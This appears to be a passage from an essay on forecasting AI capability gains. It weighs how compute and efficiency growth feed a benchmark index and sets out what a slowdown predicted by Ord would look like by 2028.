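His account also predicts a steady rise for as long as inputs keep growing exponentially. With the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in compute or efficiency adds 15 points, so compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds 9.8 points a year and efficiency that triples adds 7.1. The total of about 17 is close to the observed rate. This isn't an independent test, because the 15-point figure comes from the same index, but it shows that steady gains can depend on rapidly growing inputs.

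The index also doesn't adjust for the cost of longer reasoning. Ord wrote in February that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, and the same applies to any benchmark that ignores cost. He also thinks benchmarks have become less representative since the shift to RL, because developers train models on the kinds of task that programs can score. An index built from such tasks could rise steadily while other abilities lagged.

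These defences are reasonable, but together they could explain away almost any result, so it helps to work out what a slowdown would look like. If the contribution from compute halved, as Ord expects, the index would still rise by about 12 points a year. If the faster progress since 2024 came entirely from longer reasoning and the phase of RL that needed little compute, the rate might fall back towards 8. Distinguishing 12 points a year from 15 would take two or three years of data, because a single strong model can shift the leading score by several points. If the index is still rising by 14 or more points a year at the end of 2028, and developers haven't found a new kind of scaling or sharply improved their algorithms, Ord's forecast of a slowdown will have failed.
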